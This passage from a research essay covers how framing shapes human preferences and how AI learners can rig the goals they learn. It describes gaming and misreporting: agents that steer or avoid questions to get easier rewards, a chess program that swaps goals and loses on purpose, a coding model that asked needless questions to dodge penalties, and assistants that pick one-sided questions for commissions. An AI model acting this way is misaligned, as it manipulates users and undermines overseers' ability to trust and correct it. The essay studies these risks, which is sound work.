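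Goldin and Reck note that some people would consider only the consistent choosers, on the grounds that no one else has a preference that should count. If preferences are constructed, this is a serious possibility. The 70.9% might be a good estimate of hidden preferences, or it might include preferences attributed to people who have none.

### Removing errors to find a "true" preference

Many economists go further and use an approach that the philosopher Daniel Hausman called preference purification. They treat choices that vary with the frame as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. The best-known advocates are Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want to nudge people towards choices that make them "better off, as judged by themselves". Their standard is what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited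 cognitive ability and complete self-control.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a statistical version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The proposal is to fit prospect theory to the answers, remove the distorted probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and act on what remains. But this would not settle the disease problem, because prospect theory predicts the reversal even without those two features, and somebody would still have to decide whether to count from 600 dead or 600 alive.

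Infante and colleagues think the whole approach relies on a model of people that has no basis in psychology. It assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. They test this model with a thought experiment about Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every relevant fact. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose that nothing he knows settles how much enjoyment to give up for better health, and that he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter. Taking it breaks no rule of good reasoning, so his choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does.

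A defender could reply that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking, so SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues point out that the cafeteria would learn nothing about Joe from an arbitrary preference made up by an imaginary reasoner.

A better defence drops the inner agent and defines a person's purified preferences as those that would be consistent with the rest of her beliefs and values. This requires no hidden psychology, and it works when those other beliefs and values all support the same choice. When they don't, there can be several ways to become consistent. Someone whose choice in the disease problem changes with the frame could always take the sure programme or always take the risky one, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

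*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* compares the main approaches to preference purification and finds that they differ chiefly in how they get from a person's choices to her welfare. Some insist that what is good for her must be the same in every context, and others defer to what she chooses. When her choices change with the context, a learner can't fully follow both principles, so the dispute is partly about which one to give up.

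### When a frame is a mistake

Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. Their example is household energy, where rival suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can safely assume that customers would rather pay less, but here the options can be ranked objectively, by price. There is no such ranking for coffee mugs, which students in one experiment valued at $7.12 if they already owned the mug and $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show that either price is wrong.

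Bernheim and Rangel offer a more general test. A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood her options, for instance because she overlooked or misremembered something. A suspect choice is a mistake if it contradicts her choices in other situations where she did understand her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors wait when they notice the traffic, so stepping out doesn't show that they prefer to be hit by a car.

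This test also covers some effects of framing. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who considers only the first few options she notices and picks the best of them. If she buys one kettle when she has noticed only that one, and another when she has noticed both, it is reasonable to go by the second choice. But an observer who didn't know how many kettles she had considered would have no reason to favour either choice.

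Infante and colleagues regard removing suspect choices as similar to purification, but their objection to purification applies much less to it. The method ranks two options for a person only if her remaining, informed choices agree, and otherwise leaves them unranked. It therefore doesn't assume that everyone has a complete set of underlying preferences.

The disease problem mostly falls into this last category. If someone thought the sure programme might save more than 200 people, she misunderstood it, and a learner can reasonably discard her answer. But a person can understand that saving 200 people means losing 400 and still lean towards a different programme under each wording. Neither wording is more accurate, so the learner has no better-informed choice to use in correcting her.

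Counting frames doesn't help either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that there is no natural way to count them, since anyone can create more. So if a person picks the sure programme under most wordings, that doesn't make her other choices exceptions. An assistant that writes its own questions could produce a majority for any answer. Asking the person which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter, because that is another choice with its own frame, and she might answer differently in another setting.

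A more promising approach is to observe how people choose under better conditions. Goldin and Reck imagine customers deciding whether to let a company use their data. At first, 40% agree if they have to opt in and 65% if they have to opt out, so 25% follow the default. With a simpler form or more time, the figures might become 45% and 50%, so only 5% follow the default. The better conditions have led another 20% of customers to choose consistently. Agreement under the opt-in rule has risen by five points, so a quarter of this group want to share their data and three quarters don't. Among the customers who were consistent from the start, 53% wanted to share, so it would have been wrong to assume that the two groups had the same preferences.

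If everyone who had followed the frame became consistent in this way, that would be evidence against Infante and colleagues, at least for that kind of choice. It would not refute them, because people might construct a preference during the extra time, as the traders in experimental markets may have done. Under either explanation, the learner would have much less latitude.

Some mistakes by the woman with the job offer are easy to correct. If the question about gains left her thinking the salary was after tax when it was before tax, "go" was a mistake, and the assistant should tell her and ask again. But if she knows the salary, the rent and how often she would see her friends, and still answers differently depending on which she thought about first, she has made no error for the assistant to correct, and it still has to send one of the two emails.

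## When a learner gains by choosing whom to ask and how

The woman's answers don't settle which email her assistant should send, but if the assistant scores better when she moves, the score may determine which one it sends. Armstrong and colleagues worked out when a learner has an incentive like this. They considered systems that learn their goal while pursuing it, so asking a question can raise the score by changing the goal.

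The paper's main example is a child who is torn between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success comes more easily in banking, so a child whose goal is banking gets a reward of 10, and one whose goal is medicine gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and wants the most reward, the child will ask the mother. The child appears to be seeking advice but has already chosen the career by choosing which parent to ask.

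### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In the formal version, a history h is the full record of what the learner does and observes, such as "asked the mother, heard 'banker'". A reward function R gives every history a number. A learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function after each history:

P(R | h, ρ)

The child's learning process assigns probability 1 to the banker reward function if a parent says "banker", and to the doctor reward function if a parent says "doctor".

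A policy π is a rule for what to do at each point. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the sum over all histories

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy, and if this also holds from any point partway through. Otherwise the process is riggable, which means that the goal the learner should expect to end up with depends on what it does.

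Suppose the child can predict that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine. The sum is then the banker function if the child asks the mother and the doctor function if the child asks the father, so the process is riggable. Now suppose that, as far as the child knows, each parent is equally likely to recommend either career. The sum is then an even mix of the two functions whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable.

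An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Some fact about the world must determine the right reward function, and the learner can discover this fact but not alter it. If μ is a way the world might be, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every history,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. Asking questions changes P(μ | h), the learner's estimate of which world it is in, but not P(R | μ). The child's process passes this test if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals what both think. It fails if they might disagree, even if the child can't predict how. Take a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her makes banking certainly right and asking him makes medicine certainly right, and no single fact about that world could do both.

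An uninfluenceable process stays uninfluenceable when the learner gets extra information, as *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out, but an unriggable process can become riggable. For example, if the child who knew nothing overhears the parents disagreeing, the process becomes riggable, even though the child still treats their advice in the same way.

### Two wordings in place of two parents

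The woman's assistant is in the same position as the child, with a question about gains in place of the mother and a question about losses in place of the father. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 10 for arranging a move and 1 for writing an email to decline the job. If it adopts whichever goal she states, it gets 10 by asking about gains and 1 by asking about losses.

A consistent chooser is like a pair of parents who agree, so the assistant gains nothing by choosing her question. The size of the incentive depends on how many people follow the frame. Suppose framing affects job decisions as much as it affected the disease problem in later studies, so that 63% of people say "go" when asked about gains and 41% when asked about losses. The assistant's average score is then:

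Gains: 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 1 = 6.67

Losses: 0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 1 = 4.69

The difference of 1.98 is the share of people whom the wording sways (22%) multiplied by the 9-point difference between the two goals. The incentive disappears if the wording sways nobody or if both answers earn the same number of points.

The incentive also disappears if the assistant can't predict how a question's wording will affect the answer. An assistant with no data on framing is like the child who knows nothing about the parents' opinions. Once it has seen enough conversations to learn that questions about gains produce movers, it can rig the process. Better models of people can therefore create the incentive, even if nobody changes how the assistant interprets answers.

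A learner can also gain by including the answer in its question. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a hypothetical bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. The bot earns the most reward by telling users the password when it asks for it. "Wireheading" in the post's title means that a system interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing the task.

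If there is a fact about what the woman wants, and the learner knows how wording distorts her reports of it, then a learner that updates probabilities on her answers has no reason to rig them, since it would only be fooling itself. It would treat "go" as weak evidence after a question about gains. But a learner that starts at 50:50 and believes whatever she says is also updating probabilities, and it can steer her to either answer. As *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues, preferences aren't simply facts about the universe, so a learner needs an assumption that connects what people do to what they want. If she constructs her preference while answering, there may be no earlier fact for the probabilities to be about.

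*The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* shows how wrongly assuming that people are rational can make things worse. In its example, an AI is unsure whether people value cake or death. They answer "Cake" to a dull question, but "Death" if the AI asks seductively enough. If the AI assumes that people are rational, it can explain both answers by concluding that they value death in worlds where someone asked the seductive question and cake in worlds where someone asked the dull one. It can then ask whichever question leads to the easier task. Salant and Rubinstein's observer learned more about a shopper's tastes by recording the advertisements she saw, but recording the question doesn't help this AI, because it treats the question as part of what people want.

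### Reversing the goal without changing the average

A learner can gain by manipulating even an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a program about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the program plays white and its goal is for white to win; if tails, it plays black and its goal is for white not to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals but not the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the program swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the program can achieve its goal on either side by losing, which is much easier than winning. Its best policy is therefore to swap the goals and lose on purpose.

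The swap works because it changes which goal goes with which side without changing the average goal. An assistant could do something similar by asking about gains whenever a move is easy to arrange and about losses whenever it is hard. If half of all moves are easy, half its questions will be about gains, and an auditor who only counted questions would find no bias. The formal definition is stricter than this audit because it applies at every point in a conversation, including after the assistant has seen how hard the move would be. The assistant's process would therefore count as riggable under that definition.

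Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. Some uninfluenceable process would therefore also make the chess program swap and play to lose. A learner with an uninfluenceable process discovers its goal instead of choosing it, but somebody still has to specify which facts determine the right goal.

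### Losing reward under every goal

Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career the child ends up with.

| Goal | Reward if the child asks the mother | Reward if the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 9 | 10 |
| Medicine | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father earns one point more than asking the mother under either goal. But the child asks the mother, because asking her makes banking the goal and earns a reward of 9, while asking the father makes medicine the goal and earns a reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", which means following one policy when another is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the learning process could produce.

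A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions can't change the average of the goals it might learn. A learner with such a process that maximises its expected reward never chooses a policy that does worse than another under every goal, because that policy would also do worse under the average.

By the corresponding theorem, a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. It must also preserve mixtures, so that an even mix of two goals becomes an even mix of their replacements. One example is subtracting 1 from both goals whenever the child asks the mother.

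A riggable process doesn't always lead to waste. In the original example, the child steered the outcome but gave up nothing under either goal. By the theorem, though, some other set of rewards would make the same process wasteful. So a developer who sees an assistant ask sensible questions today can't conclude that it will keep doing so after the company changes its commissions.

### Needless questions and missing ones

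Armstrong and colleagues tested simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. Money one step north of the start is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. An agent asks a parent by walking onto that parent's square. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent has an even mix of the two goals.

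They compared this standard agent with a second one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. They stipulated that her answer was correct, so the "true reward" in the table is the reward according to her answer.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
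| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent can predict that the mother will say "banker", but its goal doesn't become banking until she says so. It spends four extra turns getting her answer, and so loses 0.4 whichever career is right.

When both parents would say "doctor", asking would replace the agent's mixed goal with one that yields very little reward, so the agent goes straight for the money. It expects a reward of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). But medicine is the correct goal, so the money earns no reward and the agent ends up with −0.1. An assistant that expects the woman to say "stay" has the same reason to avoid asking her and start looking for flats, given an even chance that she wants to move. An auditor who read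 only the questions the assistant asked would miss that it had avoided this one.

When the answers are unpredictable, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. His advice differs from the mother's half the time, which lowers the average true reward to 2.45. This is a loss only if we assume that the mother is right. If the father's advice were just as good, the agent would have lost nothing by taking the shorter walk. We have no such assumption to tell us which of the woman's two answers is correct.

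In these very small demonstrations, the agents learned by trial and error to avoid a question or to ask a pointless one, because doing so led to higher scores. This shows that a learner can find such strategies without planning to deceive anyone, but it doesn't show that a language model would find them.

### Using the answer she would have given

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable, and they explain it with an envelope. A learner can't affect its goal if we tell it to pursue the one someone wrote inside the envelope an hour ago, but it can write its own if we tell it to pursue the one that will be inside in an hour. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal that would have been inside in an hour if we had never switched it on. The learner could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what the envelope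 would otherwise have contained.

To apply this, a designer picks a fixed default policy, π₀. In each possible world, the right goal is the one that the original process would have reached if the learner had followed the default:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The default on the grid was to walk straight to the mother. The second agent could therefore take the money immediately when it knew she would say "banker", and had a reason to visit her only when it needed to find out her answer.

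This counterfactual method removes the incentive to steer the answer, but any default still frames the choice for the woman with the job offer. The right goal is "go" if the default is to ask about gains and "stay" if it is to ask about losses. If the default is to ask nothing, her decision would depend on whatever else had prompted her, such as a recruiter's email about the salary.

A designer might try to be neutral by making the default a coin toss between the two questions. The woman's goal would then be an even mix of going and staying. Arranging the move would be worth 5 (half of 10) and declining the job 0.5 (half of 1), so the assistant would arrange the move for everyone who follows the frame. If the two goals had equal rewards, the options would tie, and something else would have to decide between them.

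The remedy is still useful, because it moves the choice of frame from the learner to the designer. A designer can fix the default before knowing which answer will yield more reward, and can publish it for others to criticise. For a consistent chooser, either question would give the same result. But the assistant must estimate what each person would have said under the default, which takes much the same knowledge of framing that would let it rig the process. The method also doesn't cover preferences that change over months of use.

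Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must get a lot right in advance. This is also a practical drawback, because developers usually want to correct a system after they see what it does.

### Which systems learn and optimise at once

A learner has an incentive to rig its goal only if its behaviour affects what it learns about people and its training rewards it for the higher score that results. Many systems meet the first condition without clearly meeting the second.

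In the simplest form of RLHF, developers finish fitting the reward model before they train the language model against it. The language model can exploit mistakes in the reward model but can't alter it.

In production, developers usually keep updating the preference data and the reward models after the first pass, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Annotators may therefore compare replies that the model wrote in the previous round, so its behaviour can affect what later reward models learn. But each round of training rewards the model for its score on the current reward model, not for making the next one easier to satisfy. Two-stage RLHF thus gives the model influence over its future goal but no direct incentive to use it. An indirect incentive could arise if developers ran several versions through many rounds and kept the one with the highest final score.

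Some methods update the reward model much more often. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates it at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred training steps, using a stronger model's grades of the latest replies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model and the language model together after every batch of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the system generates sixteen replies and requests a comparison of the two whose outcome it predicts with the least certainty. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

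Savings on this scale give developers a strong reason to let learners choose their own comparisons. New comparisons also help keep a system from exploiting flaws in its reward model. Without them, the Pong agent that Christiano and colleagues trained sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Like the algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, the system of Asghari and colleagues selects comparisons for their uncertainty, not to get a particular answer. Each update still rewards the language model only for its score under the current reward model. Their tests couldn't have detected constructed preferences, because a simulated annotator made the comparisons using fixed scores for each reply. For future work, they suggest an AI that "actively frames the comparison to elicit more informative feedback", for example by asking a person to check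 its argument for why one reply is better. The learner would then choose the frame, and its argument would give the annotator a reason to prefer that reply before she had thought of any reason to prefer the other.

Other systems choose whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that decides at each step whether to act or to pay for advice, and which of several teachers to consult. The teachers differ in how much they charge and how often they make mistakes. The model assumes that they all want the same thing, so the learner cannot gain by choosing a teacher whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

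Real teachers may not agree. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers in earlier RLHF projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They treat these differences as matters of expertise or context and do not address conflicting values. If some of the disagreement is about values, a learner that favours cheap and consistent teachers will serve what those teachers want, even though it has no incentive to prefer their values.

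Both conditions are easiest to meet within a single conversation. An assistant asks a question, the user answers, the assistant acts, and the user's reaction determines its reward. If training credits the assistant for everything that led to that reward, it also rewards the choice of question.

A commercial product already learns in roughly this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Left unchecked, this would have made it edit less and less, but the engineers noticed the trend and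 changed the reward.

Composer was avoiding a penalty and, as far as the engineers report, it didn't change what anyone wanted. But training did make the model ask questions for a reason other than needing the answers. The engineers noticed because they were tracking how often Composer edited code. They would have seen no change in that measure if Composer had kept editing as often and had only learned to ask questions that led users to request easier changes.

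## How an assistant's choice of question can decide its recommendation

A shopping assistant's questions can favour particular wishes, unlike Composer's clarifying questions. Selective elicitation makes this possible even if a shopper's preferences are completely settled. The assistant still has to find out what they are, and she will tolerate only a few questions, so its recommendation depends heavily on which ones it asks.

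### How an assistant normally picks a question

Li's headphones show what a good question does. Li scores two pairs out of ten for comfort, battery life and one more quality, which we can call sound. The first pair gets 9 for sound and 4 for comfort. The second gets 4 for sound and 10 for comfort, and costs slightly more. Both get 6 for battery life. To find a shopper's utility, Li averages a pair's scores according to how much she cares about each quality, divides by ten, and takes off a little for the higher price. Two simulated shoppers have these weights:

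| Shopper | Sound | Comfort | Battery life | Utility of first pair | Utility of second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound lover | 68% | 22% | 10% | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Comfort lover | 22% | 68% | 10% | 0.530 | 0.801 |

Suppose half of an assistant's customers are like the first shopper and half are like the second, and the assistant can't tell which kind it is talking to. If it recommends the comfortable pair to everyone, the customers' average utility is 0.663. It can raise that average by asking a question first.

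One common rule is to ask the question that will most reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, use a version that plans several questions ahead. (Despite the title, they assume that people answer from an "intrinsic preference model".) In the example, this rule picks "Sound or comfort?", which tells the two shoppers apart. But the rule can pick useless questions. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that a recruiter can gain as much information, in the technical sense, by asking whether a candidate prefers coffee to tea as by asking whether she would relocate.

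A better rule rates each question by how much it improves the final decision. The value of asking a question q is

V(q) = Σ P(answer) × (expected utility of the best recommendation after that answer) − cost of asking

where the sum runs over the possible answers. After "Sound or comfort?", each shopper gets the right headphones and the average rises to 0.780. The question is therefore worth asking if it costs the shopper less than about 0.12 in time and bother.

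*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works this way. A language model makes several guesses about what the user wants, simulates her answer to each candidate question under each guess, and estimates how good the assistant's best action would be after that answer. The assistant asks a question only if it expects to do better than by acting immediately. On simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

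Companies have good reason to want assistants that ask questions. Cao and Hu (2026), in *A Solicit-Then-Suggest Model of Agentic Purchasing*, compare asking more questions with recommending more products for the customer to choose from. In their model, an assistant can halve the expected loss from a poor match by asking about twice as many questions or, if products differ in six ways, by making about eight times as many recommendations. When the assistant recommends a single product, the best questions even out its uncertainty across the product's features, so it shouldn't keep asking about comfort while it knows nothing about sound.

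### Adding a commission

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the assistant and the user share the same reward. Suppose instead that the assistant's owner earns a commission on one pair of headphones. A separate recommender takes each answer at face value and picks the pair that scores higher on whichever quality the shopper named. The choice of question then has these results:

| Question | Sound lover | Comfort lover | Average utility |
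|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or comfort? | "Sound", first pair | "Comfort", second pair | 0.780 |
| Comfort or battery life? | "Comfort", second pair | "Comfort", second pair | 0.663 |
| Sound or battery life? | "Sound", first pair | "Sound", first pair | 0.645 |

An assistant that cares only about the shoppers asks the first question. Asking about comfort and battery life instead doubles sales of the comfortable pair. If the assistant also values a commission on that pair, this question becomes the best one once the commission is worth more than a threshold slightly below 0.25 on the utility scale. If the commission is on the other pair, the assistant can sell that pair to both shoppers by asking about sound and battery life. The shoppers are then worse off on average than if it had asked nothing and recommended the comfortable pair.

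The trick works only if the assistant can predict the shoppers' answers and the recommender can't. Neither shopper cares much about battery life, so the assistant can predict that both will say "comfort", just as the child knew what each parent would recommend. If the recommender could predict this too, the answer would give it no new information, and it would ignore it.

### Li's test

Li tested 40 cases involving chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. In each case, a language model wrote one question about two products, the simulated shopper answered according to her weights, and the model then made a recommendation in response to a second prompt that didn't mention the sponsor.

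The deliberately one-sided question raised the sponsored product's share to 70%, from 40% with a neutral question about how the products differ. The milder commercial instruction left the share at 40%, and the model still asked about both qualities that distinguished the products in 39 of the 40 cases.

After the one-sided question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in all 16 cases where it was the best choice and in 12 where it wasn't. Compared with the neutral question, this left nobody better off and 12 shoppers worse off, by an average of 0.18. The average loss across all shoppers was only about 0.055 because the others lost nothing.

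Replacing the recommender made almost no difference. A model from another company made the same choice in all 120 conversations, and a simple statistical rule did nearly as much harm as the language model. Better reasoning about the transcript wouldn't have helped much, because the transcript didn't contain the information that mattered.

The test is small, and Li invented the shoppers, their weights and the payoffs. The 40 cases are 20 combinations of products and shopper, each tested twice with the sponsorship switched, and all of them follow the same pattern as the headphones example. We can't infer from the result how often real assistants mislead real people. Real shoppers can also volunteer information, while Li's could only compare the two qualities in the question. Trials with people, such as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), have tested a chatbot's whole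 sales pitch, so they don't isolate the effect of the question.

### Which checks caught the one-sided questions

Li gave 20 of the one-sided conversations to another language model to judge, without revealing the sponsor or the shopper's weights. The judge found no factual errors and found all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said. All 20 also stayed within budget. An auditor who checked only for honesty, accuracy and consistency would have approved all of them, even though five of the shoppers had lost more than 0.05.

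The check that worked was whether the question covered the main trade-off between the products. The judge marked the trade-off as missing in all 20 conversations. It could do so because it had the list of products, which showed a difference that the question left out.

Li also tried a check that calculates the most a shopper could lose from a recommendation, given her answer, and approves it if that loss is no more than 0.05. If she says she prefers comfort to battery life, she might still care only about sound. She would then lose 0.53 by taking the comfortable pair, so the check rejects it. If she says she prefers comfort to sound, she could lose at most about 0.03, so the check approves it. The check approved 34 of the 40 recommendations that followed a neutral question and 16 of those that followed a one-sided one. When it rejected a recommendation, the assistant asked a neutral question,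 which removed nearly all the loss. But Li admits that asking the neutral question first works just as well and requires one fewer question.

Both checks need a list of what might matter. A shop has one for headphones, but nobody has one for the woman with the job offer, so it would be much harder to show that her assistant had left out the main trade-off. Language models also differ in which questions they treat as worth asking. When De Lima and Yang had 11 models judge whether various pieces of information were worth pursuing, the judgments of most pairs of models correlated only moderately, between 0.2 and 0.6. A developer can therefore change what an assistant finds out about people just by switching models, even with no sponsor involved.

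### Selling the question

Economists have worked out how to auction questions to advertisers. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) imagine someone who asks a chatbot about running shoes. She runs on either trails or roads and is either experienced or a beginner, with all four combinations equally likely. One advertiser sells trail shoes and values a sale at $50, and the other sells road shoes and values a sale at $30. The chatbot can offer her one reply to click on, either "I am looking for trail running shoes" or "I am an experienced trail runner".

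With the first reply, the chatbot learns whether she runs on trails and shows the matching ad. Given how often each type of runner buys, the ad is worth $30 to the trail advertiser if she clicks the reply and $18 to the road advertiser if she doesn't, or $24 on average. The second reply identifies the trail advertiser's best customers, for whom the ad is worth $45, but only a quarter of runners will click it. The ad is worth $12 for the rest, for an average of $20.25, so the chatbot offers the first reply.

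That is probably the more useful reply for the runner too, but the calculation treats her only as a possible buyer and leaves out her own benefit. The interests of advertisers and users can diverge, particularly if the platform holds one auction for the question and another for the ad. Suppose a revealing question would leave two close rivals competing for each type of customer. The winner of the ad auction would have to pay almost everything the ad was worth, so neither rival would bid much for the question. An advertiser with broad appeal may then outbid them all for a question that reveals nothing. Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that this can destroy almost all the value of the ad. They present the work as theory and make no claims about what Google, where all three work, intends to do.

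Amazon already sells something similar. According to its *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), American advertisers have paid for clicks on AI-generated prompts since 25 March 2026, and Amazon enrols their existing campaigns automatically. Clicking on a prompt can open a conversation with Amazon's shopping assistant. Shopifreaks' *Amazon reveals pricing and measurement details for sponsored ads inside Rufus* (2026) gives an example from a leaked sales presentation, a question about why a shopper should choose a particular brand's shirt. Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt go on talking about the brand it advertises.

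In this case the shopper asks the assistant the question, so Amazon isn't using it to find out what she wants. But a conversation about why to choose one brand is unlikely to start with what its rivals do better. Advertisers can see the prompts and how many people click on them, but EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI* notes that they don't get full transcripts. Without those, advertisers couldn't check for themselves whether the conversations covered the main trade-offs.

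Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found that the major assistants that carried ads in May 2026 generally labelled them and kept them separate from the answer. This makes ads easy to recognise, but a question about comfort can influence a recommendation without mentioning a product. Qiu and Mei propose measuring commercial influence by how much a commercial arrangement increases the chance that a product is recommended. Li's increase of 30 percentage points is one such measurement. To repeat it on a real assistant, an auditor would need the company's cooperation to run the same conversations with the commercial arrangement switched off.

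### Leaving it to the user

A shopper could protect herself by telling the assistant what it didn't ask about, but only if she knows what to mention. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before answering. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

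Saracay and colleagues then tested five leading models with simulated shoppers who had the same difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right product 94% of the time when it knew all their preferences from the start, but only 28% of the time when it had to learn them in five turns of conversation. No model did better than 56% in these conversations. The researchers conclude that assistants should teach people about the options as well as question them. This is good advice for an honest assistant, but a sponsored one can also be selective about which features it explains.

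Another option is to let people decide how the assistant learns about them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* tested this with 267 people. For each person, one AI agent was given their choices from 13 pairs of gambles and another was given their written instructions. The first predicted 74% of later choices and the second 71%, while an agent given no information about the person predicted 65%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from predicting what almost anyone would choose, so the small gap between the first two agents is weaker evidence for stable preferences than it first appears. Two well-chosen decisions were as informative to an agent as a person's written instructions.

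The participants also picked one of the two agents to make decisions that could affect their pay. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Those who picked the agent with their instructions believed on average that it was the better one, but it was worse. An assistant that asks people how they want it to learn about them will find out which method they trust, but this is a poor guide to which method represents them better.

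There is also no single best method to steer people towards. The instructions worked better than the choices for 28% of participants, and the test favoured the agent that learned from choices because it judged the agents against more choices of the same kind. If someone picks safe gambles but puts a higher price on long shots, that agent might choose gambles well for her but sell them badly. With films, asking people directly seems to work well. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did, although most requests for a prediction went unanswered.

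An agent given both kinds of information still has to choose which to follow when they conflict. When a person's past choices and instructions pointed to different gambles, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A person who supplied both could therefore get a different decision depending on which company's model she used.

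## How annotation methods shape the preferences a model learns

Before anyone uses a model, its developers choose how to learn what people want. Suppose an annotator reads two replies to someone deciding whether to take a job in another city. One reply is short and warm, and the other is long and lists the drawbacks. Which reply wins may depend on whether she rates them or chooses between them, whether she can call it a tie, what she is asked to judge, and which reply she reads first.

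### From the annotator's screen to the reward model

Rating and ranking can produce different winners, much as pricing and choosing did with gambles. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of replies. Annotators scored replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted the higher-scoring reply as the winner. The result differed from the direct comparison for 59% of pairs, but in most of these cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners for 14% of pairs, or about a third of those where both produced a winner. Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between annotators, since even when everyone ranked, one annotator matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match.

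Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, using judgements from an AI model because human ones cost too much. Each reward model picked the best of 64 replies, and people judged the picks against another model's replies. When people ranked the replies, the picks of the model trained on rankings won 45.1% of the time, and those of the model trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the replies instead, the model trained on ratings did better, but by less than a percentage point. Which training format looks better can therefore depend on the format of the test.

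Later work has looked more at AI judges, which increasingly replace human ones. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed most closely with a human panel on a 0 to 5 scale and least closely on a 0 to 10 scale. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checks whether each judge's scores match its own pairwise choices. It also tests people for consistency and warns against using human annotation as an unquestioned standard.

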